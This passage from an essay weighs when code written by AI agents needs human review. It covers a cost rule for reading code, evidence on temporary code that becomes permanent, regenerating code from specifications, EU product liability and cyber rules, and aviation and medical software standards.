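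This forecast may well be right, but high scores on clearly described repairs are limited evidence for it. Human checkers would be most useful for faults that AI writers and AI reviewers both miss, and for requests whose meaning isn't in the code. Companies also need to act before they know how good the models will become, because if they learn in 2034 that the forecast was wrong, replacements won't be ready until 2042.

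A small reserve of engineers who regularly read, write and repair code without AI would be a form of insurance. If a company has 1,000 engineers who cost $200,000 each a year, having 50 of them spend one day a week on this practice would cost $2 million a year, or 1% of what it spends on engineers. That amount of practice may or may not be enough.

The reserve also needs new members. Suppose two people retire from it each year, training takes eight years and 20% of trainees leave annually. Only 17% would complete the training, so the company would need to hire about 12 beginners a year to get two experts. About 22 trainees would be in their first two years at any time. If each loses the company $60,000 a year, as in the earlier example with AI, they raise the annual cost by $1.3 million to $3.3 million. If the company has a 10% chance each year of a failure that its agents can't repair, the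 reserve pays for itself only if it saves at least $33 million each time. A large bank could easily lose that much, unlike the maker of a small phone game.

A company loses money on beginners who leave, but many of them will use their training elsewhere in the industry, which is a reason to share the cost. Garicano suggests that competitors could train people jointly, or that governments could pay part of the cost. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wages while a company provides certified training. On a salary of $80,000 that is up to $72,000, more than the $60,000 annual loss on each beginner. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts under which trainees bear the cost themselves by accepting lower pay for a period after they qualify.

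Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring beginners and to pair them with experienced engineers, an arrangement borrowed from nursing, where it is called preceptorship. LeadDev notes that the mentoring may slow a team down at first. But the beginners learn the company's own software, which is an advantage over a reserve of debuggers shared by a whole industry. Debuggers from a shared reserve could be excellent, but they would have to learn during an outage what the shop's price program does at two in the morning.

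## When unread code is acceptable

Engineers who can check code well are scarce and expensive, so companies have to decide which code those engineers should check. In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) disputes the popular claim that AI has solved programming. He argues that most of the cost of software comes after someone writes it, and that people can't be responsible for a system they don't understand. But he also lists four kinds of software that nobody strictly needs to read.

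Personal software does a chore for the person who made it. A proof of concept shows whether an idea can work and would make a viable product. Throwaway automation does a job whose results are easy to check, such as sorting 500 photos that someone can then look through. The last kind is software built to attack someone.

Ewerlöf includes attack software, which he would still keep under tight control, because the attacker wants it to do harm. The example shows that an owner's tolerance for mistakes isn't enough to make unread code acceptable, since other people may suffer from them.

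For everything else, Ewerlöf thinks how much of the code people read should depend on how much risk the software's users and owners can tolerate. Hospitals, banks and airlines can tolerate very little. It should also depend on how many people use the software, whether a failure can spread to other systems, and how soon anyone would notice it. Many developers already seemed to think this way in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers reviewed agents' work carefully, and that programmers who leave code unread generally do so only for specific uses.

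### A rule for deciding what to read

A simple rule combines these considerations. The numbers that follow are made up to illustrate it. Reading a program pays if

cost of reading < d·f·T·L

Here d is the share of faults a reader would catch, f is the number of harmful faults per year, T is the number of years people will use the program, and L is the average loss per fault. Suppose a reader catches half of all faults (d = 0.5) and the program has one harmful fault every two years (f = 0.5).

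If a script will run for two weeks and each fault would cost $500, reading it saves 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/52 × $500, or about $5, so a $100 review isn't worth the money. The same calculation for a billing service that will run for five years, where each fault would cost $20,000, gives a saving of $25,000, far more than the $2,000 a review would cost.

Better automatic checks reduce the value of reading the code, because f should count only the faults that tests and AI reviewers miss. If these checks let through one harmful fault every 25 years instead of one every two years, reading the billing code would save $2,000, which would barely cover the cost of reading it.

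The rule leaves out what people learn about the system by reading its code, knowledge that could shorten a later outage. It also covers only a single reading. A billing service keeps changing, so the company has to decide again whether to read each change, as the Claude Code team does when it sorts changes by risk.

T is the hardest number to estimate because a script can outlive its purpose. Suppose the two-week script has a one-in-ten chance of becoming the billing service. Reading it would then save an expected 0.1 × $25,000 + 0.9 × $5, or about $2,500, which is 25 times the cost of the review. Even a one-in-250 chance would justify the $100 review.

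That calculation assumes nobody would review the script when it became the billing service. If the team noticed nine out of ten such changes of use and reviewed the code then, reading every script at the start would save only about $255. If it noticed 99 out of 100, the saving would be about $30, and the team could reasonably leave its scripts unread.

### How often temporary code becomes permanent

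The one-in-ten chance is invented, and it is hard to find a real figure. The best evidence comes from things that resemble prototypes.

Office workers have made their own unreviewed software for decades in the form of spreadsheets. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users*, surveyed 1,597 people, of whom 15.7% said they made spreadsheets that often became "permanent assets" for their organisation. The figure was 47.4% among highly experienced users who built very large spreadsheets and considered them critical to their jobs, and 2.3% among less experienced people who made smaller ones. These are shares of people, so they don't give the odds that any one spreadsheet will last. They do suggest that the most important programs are the most likely to last, so a single average chance would be misleading.

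Programmers also leave temporary things in their own code. For example, the flags that let a team switch off a new feature are supposed to be removed once the feature works. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced the flags in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, and GitLab, a platform for developing software. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) summarises similar research on shortcuts that programmers admit to in comments such as "fix this later".

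| What people meant to remove | Share removed | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags in Kubernetes | 448 of 603 | Median of 734 days |
| Flags in GitLab | 3,038 of 3,442 | Median of 185 days |
| Admitted shortcuts in five open-source projects | 74.4% on average | Project averages of 82 to 613 days |

Some of the remaining flags were new and not yet due for removal. But the Kubernetes counts seem to include about 200 flags that programmers had only moved or reformatted, so the share they actually removed may be closer to 60%. About 1% of the flags in each project had already lasted longer than any removed flag.

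More direct evidence about AI-written apps comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), which collected 9,041 public projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Half of the projects took about eight days or less from first change to last, and 11% were live on the internet. The 11% doesn't measure how often prototypes become products, because many of the makers probably meant to publish from the start. The researchers also left out very small projects.

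Deng and colleagues examined 200 live apps and confirmed 1,186 security flaws in 182 of them. About 19% of the flaws came from code that was designed for a demonstration or marked as unfinished. In one app, the sign-in code had a comment that a password check still had to be added. The code logged people in without one "for now", and the app went live in that state. These flaws show how easily a shortcut that is harmless in a demonstration reaches real users. However, the study had no comparable set of human-written apps, so its figures don't show that people would have done better.

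AI may make such mistakes more common. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) argues that engineers who built prototypes by hand usually knew which shortcuts they had taken and had a chance to fix the problems while turning the prototype into a product. It describes AI-built prototypes that look finished from the start. TechTarget reports that at many companies, an employee's quick tool can go live with a single click and no review.

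Prototypes may also lack the tests that would make them safer to keep. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, found tests in 52.8% of 335 projects whose makers described them as vibe coded, compared with about 90% of popular projects. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests was rising quickly, though, and reached 72.2% in late 2026.

### Making code expire

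Kubernetes programmers write a planned removal version beside some flags, for example "remove in 1.36". Such a note works only if someone acts on it. An automatic check could enforce the deadline by blocking new releases until someone removes the code or postpones its removal. For a script that nobody releases, the company could issue a database password that expires after two weeks.

An expired password could disrupt work for people who rely on the script, so the company should warn them first. If several departments object, the company will know that the script has become permanent and needs a review.

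A company could also require a review whenever a program's use changes, whatever its age, such as when a second person starts using it, when it first handles customers' data, or when someone schedules it to run every night. The hosting service could enforce this by keeping one-click release for test data and requiring approval before a program connects to real data. Limiting access to data also reduces L. In *Disposable Implementations*, Treude (2026) describes the engineer Max Kanat-Alexander's proposal to make software more disposable in this way.

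Nobody seems to have tested which of these measures works. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and industry writing, found 20 sources with advice on when to avoid vibe coding, but none that had evaluated the advice.

The safest course is to throw the prototype away and build the product separately. *How do you add tests to a proof-of-concept?* (ploeh blog, 2025) explains that managers have often resisted this because they think of programming as typing and don't want to pay for the same typing twice. That objection is much weaker now that an agent can do the typing. *Proof of Concept as a First-Class Architectural Decision Instrument* (2026) recommends discarding a prototype's code but keeping the experiment, including its scenarios, measurements and conclusions. An agent could build the product from those records, and an engineer could review it.

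### Replacing code instead of repairing it

Some people want to treat all code this way. Treude calls this regeneration. When a requirement changes, agents write a new program from the specification, tests and other records, and the team retires the old one. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) argues for it. Teams would maintain software by changing the specification, so the code would never drift from what its owners want.

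Regeneration removes one cause of accumulating faults, because agents no longer build on flawed code. But each new program can have its own faults. If a service has 40 faults and its replacement has 30, the replacement may still not be better in practice, because users had learned to avoid many of the old faults and have not encountered the new ones.

The old program may also contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. Treude gives the example of a service that handles failed payments. After an incident, someone added a safeguard to its retry logic but never documented or tested it. The agents leave the safeguard out of the next version, which passes every test and goes into use.

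This risk grows each time a team regenerates the code. If a team regenerates a service every month, and each new version has a 2% chance of losing an important behaviour, the chance of losing at least one within two years is about 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴).

When a team replaces a program's code, much of the surrounding system stays in place. An online shop's database might hold five years of orders with discounts recorded in pence. A new program that reads them as pounds will get every refund on those orders wrong. A delivery company's software may require the shop's data in a certain order, and the accountants may have a spreadsheet that depends on how the shop rounds prices. The new program has to work with all of these, so the team has to keep an exact, up-to-date description of them.

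Such descriptions can be longer than the code. Treude describes an experiment in which Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line part of a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions and required behaviour. All three versions passed the 37 checks, but the records, including the code for the checks, took up 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the original. classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes a library published without any code, as 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests, which Claude turned into 250 lines of Python.

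The ratio might be better for larger programs, but these two examples suggest that regeneration moves much of the upkeep from the code to the specification and tests. Someone still has to read those, and faults can build up in them too.

A larger project that Treude cites replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program written by agents. The team ran the same tests on both versions. They had to throw away the first set of tests, also written by an agent, because it checked nothing. The old code served as the specification, so any bugs in it became part of the requirements. The project was also a single replacement, so it is weak evidence about a system that agents rewrite every month.

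Maintenance may also be getting easier. Treude reports an informal experiment in which tidying a 17,000-line file written by an agent let an agent make the same later change while processing 83% less text. For now, regeneration looks most promising for small parts of a system that have clear boundaries and thorough tests.

### Who pays for a fault

The result of the reading rule depends on whose losses L includes. Suppose each fault in the billing service costs $20,000, but the company pays only $1,000 of that and its customers pay the rest. A $2,000 review would save the company only $1,250, so the company would skip it, even though it would save $25,000 in total. Liability law can correct this by making the company pay for more of the harm.

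The EU has extended its law on defective products to software. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU has corrected by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The text published by Lexaris treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or online, and its developer as the manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, so a company can't escape liability by showing that it followed a careful process.

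An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. According to the European Parliament's summary, they can ask a court for relevant evidence the manufacturer holds. Reed Smith adds that courts can require the evidence in a form people can understand, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company with unread code could hand over test results and agents' logs, but it might have nobody who could explain them.

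Most countries will let manufacturers defend themselves by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That defence probably won't help a company that chose not to read its code, if an ordinary reviewer could have found the defect.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whom the billing service overcharged would have to rely on other law. The directive leaves claims under contracts and other national rules in place. A leak of customers' addresses would also usually fall under other laws, such as those on data protection.

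The EU's new product liability rules don't affect private scripts as long as they stay private. They also exempt free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. But a personal tool can quickly become a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, describes building his own tools with Claude Code in Austria, and plans to start testing an email app with its first outside users in mid-December. He thinks the liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that build software, and warns that a faulty update or a missing security update can make them liable.

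Member states are adopting the directive at different speeds. Late in the summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted only three of the 27 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) that had finished writing it into national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new rules take effect on 9 December. As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

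A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of digital products, including apps. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act's main requirements, on secure design and repairing flaws, apply from December 2027.

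Neither law requires anyone to read code. They raise the cost of faults and leave companies to decide how to prevent them.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation and medical-device standards are more specific about how companies must check software. The main aviation standard, DO-178C (2011), grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. For levels A to C, the manufacturer must show that the code meets its detailed requirements and that every part of the code traces back to a requirement. An AI agent that added a helpful extra function would therefore create a problem even if the function worked.

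Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software lets a plane reverse its engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers must try pulling the lever on the ground, pulling it in mid-air, and leaving it unpulled on the ground.

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks, but it allows a tool to do this instead of a person. If nobody checks the tool's output, the manufacturer has to show that the tool is reliable enough for the job. That is feasible for a program that applies fixed rules, but it would be much harder for a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

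The medical-device software standard, IEC 62304, was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It puts software in class C if a failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the injury would be less serious, and in class A if no injury is likely. For classes B and C, the manufacturer has to set criteria for each unit of code, verify that the unit meets them and record the result. Class C adds criteria for matters such as memory use and fault handling. The manufacturer can choose how to verify the code and may use tests and static analysis as well as human review.

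These standards apply only to certain products, and other software can still do serious harm. One of the live apps that Deng and colleagues examined, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. A system that only stores records or books appointments usually isn't a medical device, so its owner could deploy it without meeting IEC 62304 or having anyone read the code.
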